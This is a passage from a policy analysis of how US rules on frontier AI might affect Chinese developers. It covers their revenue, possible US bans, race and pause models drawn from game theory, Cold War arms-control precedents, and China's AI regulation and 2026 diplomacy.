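Z.ai is harder to assess because its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* breaks down its $142 million in revenue by how customers run the models, not by region. The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom* called China Z.ai's primary market and said the company was expanding in Southeast Asia. By March 2026, its coding subscription had more than 242,000 paying developers in 196 countries, according to notes from the investor service Dolphin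 Research, but that figure doesn't show how much revenue came from each country.

These figures are small by American standards. The broker KGI (2026) compared the two listed companies with OpenAI and Anthropic in July, and NDTV reported on Moonshot's sales, citing Bloomberg.

| Developer | Revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $117 million | First half of 2026 |
| Z.ai | $142 million | First half of 2026 |
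| Moonshot AI | About $300 million a year | Rate in June 2026 |
| OpenAI | About $25 billion a year | Rate in spring 2026 |
| Anthropic | $47 billion a year | Rate in May 2026 |

With the half-year figures doubled, the three Chinese companies together earned about 1% as much as the two American ones. Z.ai was growing so fast that KGI put its latest annualized revenue at about $1 billion, which would raise the share to about 2%. 80,000 Hours gives a higher figure, about 10%, for China's six leading AI companies, probably because it includes large firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

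### Why heavy use brings in little money

Chinese models look much stronger when measured by tokens. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. By July, seven of the top ten were Chinese, including the first six, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed as politicizing* reported that Chinese models also held the top four places over a 30-day period in November.

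OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its users can also easily pick the cheapest of many models. AI Proem attributes Chinese models' lead on OpenRouter to price rather than capability.

Z.ai's launch of GLM-5.3-Flash shows that heavy use of a model can bring in relatively little revenue. Before the release, the company offered the model anonymously on OpenRouter and a similar platform, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, that usage would bring in about $6.2 million. At its May revenue rate, Anthropic earned that much in about 70 minutes.

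The developer may not receive even that, because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and charge for it. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb pays those providers for the computing. Downloads are an even poorer guide to revenue, since one downloaded copy may serve millions of people or nobody, and its maker usually earns nothing in either case.

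Z.ai has looked for a way around this. In March it began exploring deals in which overseas hosts would offer its closed models and share the revenue from each request, according to Dolphin Research. If Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed, they will earn more from foreign customers and have more to lose from American rules.

### What the United States restricts now

Existing American limits on Chinese models mostly cover government computers. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025, and in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. A month earlier, Reuters had found that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Private companies can still use Chinese models, and Hindustan Times notes that Washington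 has not punished any Chinese AI company.

The administration has considered going further. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises several options that Axios reported in July. The government could put Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issue security warnings, or make American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. In November officials were discussing a milder plan, under which companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI.

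Congress may want further restrictions on Chinese models. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also conclude that the United States has no open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

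### How far a ban on open-weight models could reach

A ban can't remove copies that people have already downloaded, but running the largest models takes expensive equipment. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria cites an estimate that running Kimi K3, which has more than two trillion parameters, takes about a dozen advanced chips and a couple of million dollars. So most users have to rent access from a host. There are few large American hosts, and they are easy to identify, as are business users such as banks and hospitals that already answer to a regulator.

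Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, thinks the government could discourage Chinese models without banning them. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder. But he warns against frightening the big cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to less trustworthy hosts. OpenAI competes with Chinese models, though his warning goes against its commercial interest.

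Modified models would also be hard to classify. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of the Chinese model Kimi. A regulator would have to decide whether Composer 2 is still a Chinese model, and how much additional training would make it American.

If the US banned hosting Chinese models, American hosts would lose sales and American users would lose a cheap option, but a developer that gives its weights away would lose little revenue. A ban on paid subscriptions and direct access would hurt Chinese developers more, especially MiniMax. Neither ban would apply to customers in other countries, unless Washington also used sanctions to pressure foreign hosts.

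### Whether buyers would switch to Chinese models

When Kimi K3 reached first place on a coding leaderboard in July, Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs it, said investors might have to rethink the industry if businesses increasingly preferred free Chinese models to expensive American ones, according to NDTV.

American rules might not push many customers to Chinese models. Businesses that use Chinese models mainly choose them for being cheap and good enough. If a Chinese model does a job for a fifth of the American price, adding 1% or 2% to the cost of training American models would change few decisions. If the rules delayed American releases only briefly, the best model on the market would still be American. Customers who want the most capable model would have a reason to switch only if the delay used up most of the lead that publicly available American models have over Chinese ones.

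Restrictions on what a model will do may matter more. Zakaria says people are already upset about the safeguards on Fable 5, and thinks a Chinese model of similar ability without them could win many users. A US government order also cut off foreign customers' access to Fable 5 for a time in June. A company in Germany or India might accept a somewhat weaker model if it could keep a copy that no government can switch off.

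ChinaTalk concludes that revenue lost by American laboratories would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Customers could stay with older American models or use American open-weight ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. They could also run Chinese models on American hosts without paying their developers. Chinese companies may not have the chips to serve many more people. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because it had almost run out of computing capacity.

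By a rough calculation, Chinese developers would have to win well over 1% of their American rivals' business to add much to their research budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned about $72 billion a year on KGI's figures. If customers who accounted for 1% of that moved to Chinese developers and paid a fifth as much, the developers would gain $144 million a year. That is about 28% of the $517 million a year that MiniMax and Z.ai together earned at the rate of early 2026. But MiniMax keeps only about 18% of its revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. At that margin, the new sales would contribute $26 million, or about 2% of what the two companies spend on research in a year. If 10% of the American revenue moved, the contribution would be about a fifth of their research spending, provided they had enough chips to serve the new customers.

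### Whether lost sales would slow research

MiniMax and Z.ai currently fund little of their research from sales. In the first half of 2026, MiniMax's gross profit was $21 million, or 7% of the $297 million it spent on research and development. Z.ai's gross profit covered 12% of its research spending. Losing all its foreign customers would have cost MiniMax profit equal to about 4% of its research budget, assuming those customers were as profitable as its Chinese ones.

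Investors pay for most of the rest. In July MiniMax raised about $2 billion from new shares and convertible bonds, enough for more than three years of research at its recent rate of spending. Z.ai raised about $4 billion from a share sale, enough for about six years. The money will run out sooner because research spending is rising; MiniMax's rose 139% in a year.

Investors buy shares partly because they expect large sales later, so a company shut out of rich markets would be worth less. Investors' confidence can change quickly. MiniMax's shares closed at HK$752.50 on 2 March, according to CnTechPost, but in July the company sold new ones at HK$268. To raise the same amount, it had to give up almost three times as much of the company as it would have in March. KGI reports that Z.ai's market value halved in mid-July. If investors were already nervous, a ban could hurt a company more by lowering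 its share price than by reducing its sales.

The largest Chinese developers depend less on AI sales or new investors than smaller ones do, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for research with revenue from shopping, games and advertising. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, so it could keep a very large user base even if Americans stopped using it.

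State support would also soften the loss. The two House chairmen allege that Beijing uses government support and low prices to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. Xi Jinping endorsed open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk thinks Chinese policy treats AI as another export that should be cheap and widely available. A government that valued wide use more than profit could make up for the lost American revenue, which is modest by the standards of Chinese industrial policy. However, no public figures show how much support the model developers receive.

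Users provide training data and feedback as well as money. Z.ai says it trains its models on records of long coding tasks collected through its developers and partners, and that distributing open models widely brings feedback from real work. Losing American programmers could therefore make its models worse at the tasks those programmers set. Z.ai would lose less where an American host runs the model, because the host holds most of that information.

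Chinese companies already use most of their computing power to serve customers, so a sudden increase in foreign demand could slow their research in the short run. Losing customers could briefly help research by freeing some chips for it. This matters less as companies use more domestic chips to serve users. Z.ai says it now serves users at scale on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips.

Losing the American market would therefore probably do little to slow Chinese research in the first year or two. Over a longer period, it could considerably hurt start-ups such as MiniMax if investors stopped funding their losses.

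### Whether Chinese developers would adopt American rules everywhere

Companies sometimes follow a large market's rules worldwide because that is cheaper than making separate products. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the European Union's influence over foreign firms. For example, Apple switched new iPhones worldwide to the USB-C connector after the EU required it. If American AI rules had the same effect, they would bind Chinese developers without any agreement with Beijing.

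Bradford gives five conditions. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The rules must also govern something that can't easily move away, such as sales to local consumers. Finally, it must be impractical or too expensive for companies to make one version for the strict market and another for the rest.

The United States meets some of these conditions, since it is a large market and its courts can reach companies with American users. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in an American court in 2025, and MiniMax says it can't predict what its intellectual-property cases will cost. But the market's value to each Chinese developer is unclear. Even for MiniMax, all countries outside mainland China together account for 60.8% of revenue, so the American share must be lower.

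Whether a developer can make separate versions depends on the rule and the model. A company with a closed model could launch it in China at once and in the United States after a 30-day test, and could use different filters in each country. An open-weight model can't have separate launch dates, because anyone in the United States can download a file published in Hangzhou. A developer that wanted American approval before any American had the model would have to get it before publishing the model anywhere. An American testing rule could therefore delay a Chinese open-weight release worldwide, but only if the developer valued legal access to American hosts and businesses more than an early launch.

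Limits on training are the least likely to spread. A developer that accepted an American cap on compute would have a weaker model in every market, including China, where its rivals would face no such cap. Hardly any company would accept that to sell in the United States.

Chinese developers would find testing much easier to accept. Z.ai says that outside security teams already examine its models before it releases the weights, and that it gives only verified researchers access to the most sensitive hacking abilities. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who has visited Chinese laboratories, has the impression that researchers there intend to make models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of compute. If she is right, voluntary American standards would have little influence on them, but a legal condition for selling in the United States might have some.

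That influence depends on letting developers that meet the standard into the market. The House chairmen's recommendations would exclude models because they are Chinese, however well they perform in a safety test, so a Chinese developer would gain nothing in those markets by changing how it tests or trains. For the rest of the economy, Congress can still choose between a ban, which would protect American developers' sales at home, and a common standard, which would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to test their models more carefully.

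## How one side's restraint changes the other's effort: models and history

The speed of Chinese AI development depends partly on chips, foreign models and money, and partly on how hard the developers and their government try. US rules could raise or lower that effort, and theory does not settle which. If AI is a race for a prize, a slower leader improves the follower's chances, so the follower may try harder. But the follower may ease off when the leader slows if it was racing mainly out of fear of the leader.

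### Hope and fear

The first idea comes from the economics of patent races, in which firms compete to be first with the same invention. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled two firms that decide at each stage how much to spend. The leader spends more than the follower, and both spend more as the gap narrows. A firm far behind spends less because it will probably lose, which lets the leader spend less as well. An American rule that narrowed the US lead could therefore encourage Chinese developers to spend more.

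The second idea is the security dilemma, which Arbel and Tokson apply to AI. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma is most severe when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive work on frontier AI is hard to tell apart, since a model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them. American restraint would reduce fear in Beijing only if Chinese leaders could see it and did not suspect that the dangerous work was continuing elsewhere.

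Strict US regulation might make the lead look both easier for China to win and less urgent, so its effect on Chinese effort depends on which change is larger.

### An illustrative contest

Suppose the United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and each government values winning over losing at *V*, counting profits, prestige and fear of what the rival would do with the lead. If the United States spends *x* and China spends *y*, the American chance of winning is *ax*/(*ax* + *y*), where *a* is how much further a dollar of American spending goes because of better chips and a stronger research base. Nobody has measured *V* or *a* for AI, so the figures below are only illustrative.

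Each country does best by spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. Both then spend the same amount, *Va*/(1 + *a*)².

| American advantage *a* | American chance of winning | Spending by each country |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.16*V* |
| 2 | 67% | 0.22*V* |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25*V* |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.22*V* |

If US rules cut *a* from 4 to 2, each country's spending rises by about 39%. Spending falls below its old level only if restraint also lowers the value both countries place on the prize by more than about 28%. If restraint lowered only Beijing's valuation, a drop of about 21% would keep Chinese spending from rising.

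A release delay would hardly change *a*, because American research would continue. A cap on training compute would lower *a* and tighter export controls would raise it, so in this contest a government could combine the two and leave Chinese effort unchanged. But if Beijing took the controls as proof that Washington wanted to hold China down, *V* would rise, and spending would rise in proportion.

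A law could also limit American effort directly. Starting from *a* = 4, if it halved American spending and China was free to respond, Chinese spending would rise from 0.16*V* to about 0.25*V*. If the law instead brought a near-total halt, cutting American spending to a sixteenth of its original level, China would go back to spending 0.16*V*, because that would now give it an 80% chance of winning. A follower can therefore reduce its effort because it is less afraid or because it expects to win easily, and only the first is good for Washington.

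The contest assumes one winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a two-country model, gives the winner a payoff of 1 and a country that loses safely a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is small, neither country gains much by taking risks to come first. The contest also measures effort rather than progress. Spending 39% more might add little to China's next year of models while chips are scarce, though it could do more for its domestic chip industry over a decade.

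### Safety in a race

Besides working harder, developers may be able to gain speed by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

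When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more care than that, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and win. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but their model can be extended to add one. Suppose a law sets a minimum safety level for the leader alone. A minimum of 0.5 or less changes nothing, because the leader would choose 0.5 anyway. If the minimum is 0.6, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 70%. If it is 0.8, the follower wins and the risk is about 50% again. If it is 1, the leader is so slow that the follower can win with a safety level near 0.7,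 and the risk falls to about 30%.

This supports the officials' fear that one-sided rules would give China the lead, but not the claim that such rules always make the world less safe. The worst rule in the example is moderately strict. A rule such as a compute cap could also reduce the leader's capability. If it halved the lead to 0.15, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.25 unless the law also required precautions.

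Enmity and the number of teams also affect the risk. With *μ* at 2 and two teams whose capabilities are public, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from about 42% to 23%. If nobody knows any team's capability, two fully hostile teams take every precaution, while five run a 60% risk of disaster. American companies also race one another, so a law that stopped them from competing on safety might reduce danger at home even if China did not respond. The model's one-sided case doesn't include this benefit because the model has only one American team.

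All of this assumes that the team with the best score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, the odds of winning depend on the difference between the two countries' scores, multiplied by a number *m* that they call decisiveness. Luck matters a lot when *m* is low, but when *m* is very high, the country with the better score almost always wins and the results match those of the older model.

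How much a one-sided rule lowers a country's chance of winning therefore depends heavily on *m*. If a law makes one of two equally capable countries choose a safety level 0.2 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 40% when *m* is 2, but to about 12% when *m* is 10. Recursive self-improvement would probably make AI more decisive, which means a higher *m*. A safety rule adopted before then would reduce the United States' chance of winning less than the same rule adopted during the acceleration.

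Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined a case in which the loser's tests are dangerous as well as the winner's. In the model, each country then takes less care, because it gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This case resembles AI, where a Chinese laboratory could have a serious accident while trailing an American one. American rules would leave that danger in place.

Knowing more about a rival can make a race safer or more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues write in their summary that more information increases the danger, but their results include an exception when enmity is low and capability matters little. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. A country that knows it is far behind may stop taking risks, while two countries that discover they are close may take more.

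The missile race of the 1950s shows how overestimating a rival can make a country build faster. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and American planners believed they were far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could similarly push Washington to speed up, and Beijing could just as easily overestimate secret American models.

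Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied how a country's position in a race affects its willingness to use a technology before it is safe. A laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, it gambles, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. China is a capable laggard, so if its relationship with the United States is very hostile, an American rule that let it catch up could make it more careful. Patent-race models predict that catching up increases effort, so China might put more money into AI and still take more care in using it.

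### When a rival matches a pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models one competitor slowing down and waiting to see whether the other follows, which the safety models above do not. Two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

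Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit, and *g* the speed of safety research, where a developer's top speed is 1. If the risk of disaster, averaged in a particular way, is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), neither firm can be relied on to hold back. If it is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, unconditional racing and mutual restraint are both stable. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, mutual restraint can last, and unconditional racing is no longer each firm's best reply to the other. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

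In the middle range, the outcome depends on how the leader expects its rival to respond. In one example, the leader slows down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, both remain safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. This small loss is enough to deter the leader from slowing down if it expects its rival to keep racing.

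In the form of restraint modeled here, the follower keeps going at full speed when the leader slows down, and both hold back only once the follower has caught up. This complicates Amodei's plan to slow down within the American lead. If Beijing behaved like the follower in this model, it would start to match American restraint only after the lead was gone, so keeping a lead of several months would protect the United States but also delay China's own restraint.

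Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm's rival can see its internal models only after a delay, the firm can build a lead before the rival notices. When the risk of disaster is moderate, mutual restraint survives only if the delay is short. When the risk is high, restraint can survive any delay, because the firms fear disaster more than they value the lead.

There is a little evidence about how people behave in such situations. In a laboratory game, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponent's previous move and that those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This gives some hope that one country's restraint would encourage the other's, but it also suggests that a trailing country would be harder to persuade. The results may not apply to countries, since the players did not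 have to answer to ministries, investors or security services.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on a richer exercise in which participants played governments and AI companies. Organisers of 43 of these games reported that countries sometimes agreed to slow down, but even then trust was difficult and deception was common. Races often ended with the losing bloc using force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. These are the organisers' recollections, and the game's design may have encouraged such endings, but they illustrate that a country falling behind has options other than working harder.

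Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how much monitoring a joint pause would need. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances undetected while the other pauses, 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances, and 1.0 if both race. Without monitoring, advancing is better whatever the rival does. If cheating were discovered in time, the rival would resume development and each country would get 1.0. Cheating therefore stops being the better choice once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

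Detecting cheating in time gets harder as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the countries would no longer find the necessary monitoring worthwhile after about 19 months.

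His figures also show how much the value of a pause depends on what happens at the end of a race. If the first country to reach the final stage ends the danger from both, for example by intervening against the other, a year's pause by the leader alone cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% from a joint pause. If each country's AI remains dangerous until that country finishes, even a two-year joint pause leaves the chance at 79%. The figures can't show whether American restraint would change Chinese effort, because Gan fixes the follower's behaviour in advance: it runs at full speed when the leader pauses alone and stops when the pause is joint.

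### Three Cold War cases

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. This was a fairly small sacrifice, because the country had nuclear weapons and his advisers saw little military use for biological ones. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections. Moscow then greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the work took place in closed cities that most maps left out. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

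American restraint did not reduce Soviet effort in this case, partly because Soviet officials doubted that the restraint was real. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were lying until he visited their old facilities in 1991. Inspections might have corrected that belief much earlier. Fear was probably not the only motive, since the Soviet military also saw an opportunity in a weapon that its rival had abandoned. The contest model does not include this second motive, because in that model a country needs to spend very little once its rival has given up.

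Nuclear testing was easier to monitor. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain could each detect large explosions by their fallout and shock waves, although small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, and the United States and Britain went ahead with their own tests that summer. All three countries stopped in November, as they negotiated a permanent ban.

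The moratorium lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. Dozens more followed that autumn, including the largest in history. The Soviet Union had prepared in secret while observing the halt. The United States could detect tests but not preparations for them, so it resumed with smaller underground tests and took until the following April to return to atmospheric testing.

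The effort continued despite that failure. In June 1963 President Kennedy promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric testing, and eight weeks later the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. They limited the ban to tests that each could detect from outside the others' borders. The two superpowers had also nearly gone to war over Cuba the previous October, which gave them a new reason to reduce tension.

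The reciprocal cuts of 1991 were the most successful. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones from its ships and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. Thousands of weapons left active service without a treaty or inspections. American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises, since it was easier for outsiders to see weapons leaving a ship than to confirm that they had been dismantled.

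By then the weapons had become a burden to both sides. A coup against Gorbachev had failed in August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments worried about who would control the warheads scattered across its republics. Relations were also better than they had been for decades. Bush's announcement probably gave Gorbachev political cover for cuts he already had reasons to make, so its quick success is weak evidence that restraint can change a rival's goals.

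Seeing the Soviet Union stop nuclear testing was not enough to make the United States stop too. Gorbachev halted all Soviet tests in August 1985. The United States could see this but went on testing, because the Reagan administration thought it needed tests to modernise and maintain its weapons. Gorbachev ended the halt in February 1987.

### How far AI resembles these cases

American rules would be easier to observe than Nixon's laboratories were, because Beijing could read the statute, follow the court cases and read the companies' objections. Physical limits would also be partly visible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests that countries can probably see much of one another's AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. It is much harder to see what a data centre is doing, so a Chinese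 official could suspect, as Alibek did, that a secret government project had taken over the forbidden work.

Some rules would convince China of US restraint more than others. A release delay would do little to calm Chinese fears, because Beijing would know that American research was continuing. A limit on training compute would be a clearer signal, particularly if outside inspectors could confirm it, but the US would also give up more of its lead. Washington would find it hard to persuade Beijing that it was making a concession without giving something up.

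China would also give up more by matching US limits on frontier AI than Gorbachev gave up by withdrawing old artillery shells in 1991. The weapons withdrawn then had lost much of their use, while frontier models earn money, help scientists and may strengthen an army. The two cases would be more alike if AI accidents convinced both governments that their own most advanced systems threatened them, which is also the condition under which Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint lasts.

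*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that stays out of one dangerous technology. Washington could offer China research on safeguards or medical uses of AI. But a more valuable offer would do more to undermine the export controls that make American restraint seem safe.

Work could also resume faster in AI than it did in nuclear testing. After the Soviet tests of 1961, the United States needed months to prepare a full response, but the Soviet Union could not disarm it in that time. An American developer could restart a paused training run within days if its chips and staff were still in place. Gan recalls that an American assessment of verification for the START nuclear treaty separated detecting a violation from judging its importance and responding in time. US rules could allow for a timely response by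 keeping the paused capacity intact and letting the president or Congress lift the limits quickly if a Chinese developer surged ahead.

Finally, the Cold War governments owned the weapons they were limiting. Most frontier AI belongs to companies that also compete with domestic rivals. Chinese development would therefore slow only if the government in Beijing, being less fearful, imposed rules or cut subsidies, or if the companies themselves saw less to gain from speed.

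## Whether Beijing would answer US rules with its own

Chinese regulators can restrain a technology company quickly. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, days before it was due. The next summer they ordered app stores to drop DiDi, a ride-hailing service. Beijing could therefore match American limits on frontier AI if it wanted to. So far it has mainly controlled what AI services offer the public and has hardly limited how developers train their strongest models.

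### What China regulates and what it leaves alone

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads most of this work. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, from the end of 2021, require companies to let users switch off personalised feeds and to register algorithms that could sway public opinion. Rules from 2022 require labels on realistic fake images, voices and videos. The 2023 rules on generative AI introduced the security assessments for public chatbots. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content more generally. In 2026 Beijing added rules on AI agents and on services that imitate human companions. A draft of the companion rules included reminders for users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

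The chatbot assessments mostly test political and social content. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Developers must also check samples of their training data for illegal material, but this doesn't limit how large or capable a model may become.

The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that its developer doesn't offer to the Chinese public, and no published Chinese rule caps training compute or restricts automated AI research.

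Regulators may not test for dangerous abilities either. Aqib Zakaria told ChinaTalk in July that he didn't think they checked models for hacking or biological skills. His colleague Irene Zhang doubted that officials knew so little, because the CAC is probably in close contact with the labs.

### Why Beijing regulates

Matt Sheehan argued in a 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that control of information was the main motive for China's early AI rules. The Communist Party worried that news apps were deciding what people read. The algorithm rules also had social aims, such as protecting delivery drivers from the schedules apps set. The companion rules also reflect a concern with social stability.

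The Chinese government's wish for growth discourages strict rules. The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese AI laws give the public little protection and mainly signal that the state supports the industry. She thinks this leniency gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage but makes a serious accident more likely. Her account fits the government's later decision to leave a general AI law out of its 2025 legislative plan, after listing one in its plans for 2023 and 2024.

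Beijing has paid more attention since 2024 to AI safety, in the sense of keeping control of powerful systems. In July 2024 the party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. That September a national standards committee published a voluntary framework that lists loss of human control among the risks. Xi Jinping went further at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, calling for technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, as quoted by ChinaTalk.

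American rules would do little to change the Chinese Communist Party's reasons for controlling information. They could weaken the objection that Chinese limits on AI would hurt growth, because Chinese companies would no longer be the only ones held back. But Chinese leaders would still need a reason to want the limits, and that reason would probably have to be fear of accidents or unrest.

### How Beijing received the slowdown debate

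The Chinese foreign ministry responded on 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI, and he called for open and inclusive development. In the remarks Qi quotes, he neither supported nor ruled out a slowdown.

The experts in Qi's article, published by the state-run Global Times, were more hostile. Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others. But Zhou also thought that no country could deal with AI alone and that the major economies should coordinate. Their comments show which arguments Beijing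 is willing to have published, and may not match what its leaders say in private.

Xi's Shanghai speech combined safety with strong support for open-source AI. Zakaria suggests that Chinese officials see AI as an ordinary technology like the internet, which a country should spread widely while maintaining good cybersecurity, so they don't see the conflict between safety and open source that Americans often do. If he is right, an American slowdown would look to them more like a commercial opportunity than a warning. Jordan Schneider, also of ChinaTalk, thinks this attitude could change quickly if something frightened Chinese leaders. He also compares the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos speech, in which Xi promised openness shortly before China put economic pressure on South Korea.

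China has consistently supported global AI governance. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Chinese ambassador Fu Cong's resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. On 28 September 2026 Guo called talks with Washington an "important pathway" and asked for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

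None of this shows that Beijing is willing to slow down. The 2024 resolution was meant to spread AI. A government can sincerely want common standards and a UN forum while its companies train models as fast as their chips allow. At the White House in September, Xi repeated his call for human control of AI, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but almost every developer claims to share that goal, and it doesn't restrict how fast they work. An offer to limit training compute or automated research would be much stronger evidence of a willingness to slow down.

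### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and that November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026.

The first written results came in September. Negotiators met before Xi's state visit to Washington and held exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Bessent used those meetings to press for a channel for the two governments to warn each other about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

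A White House fact sheet of 25 September, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is almost the same but refers to artificial intelligence throughout.

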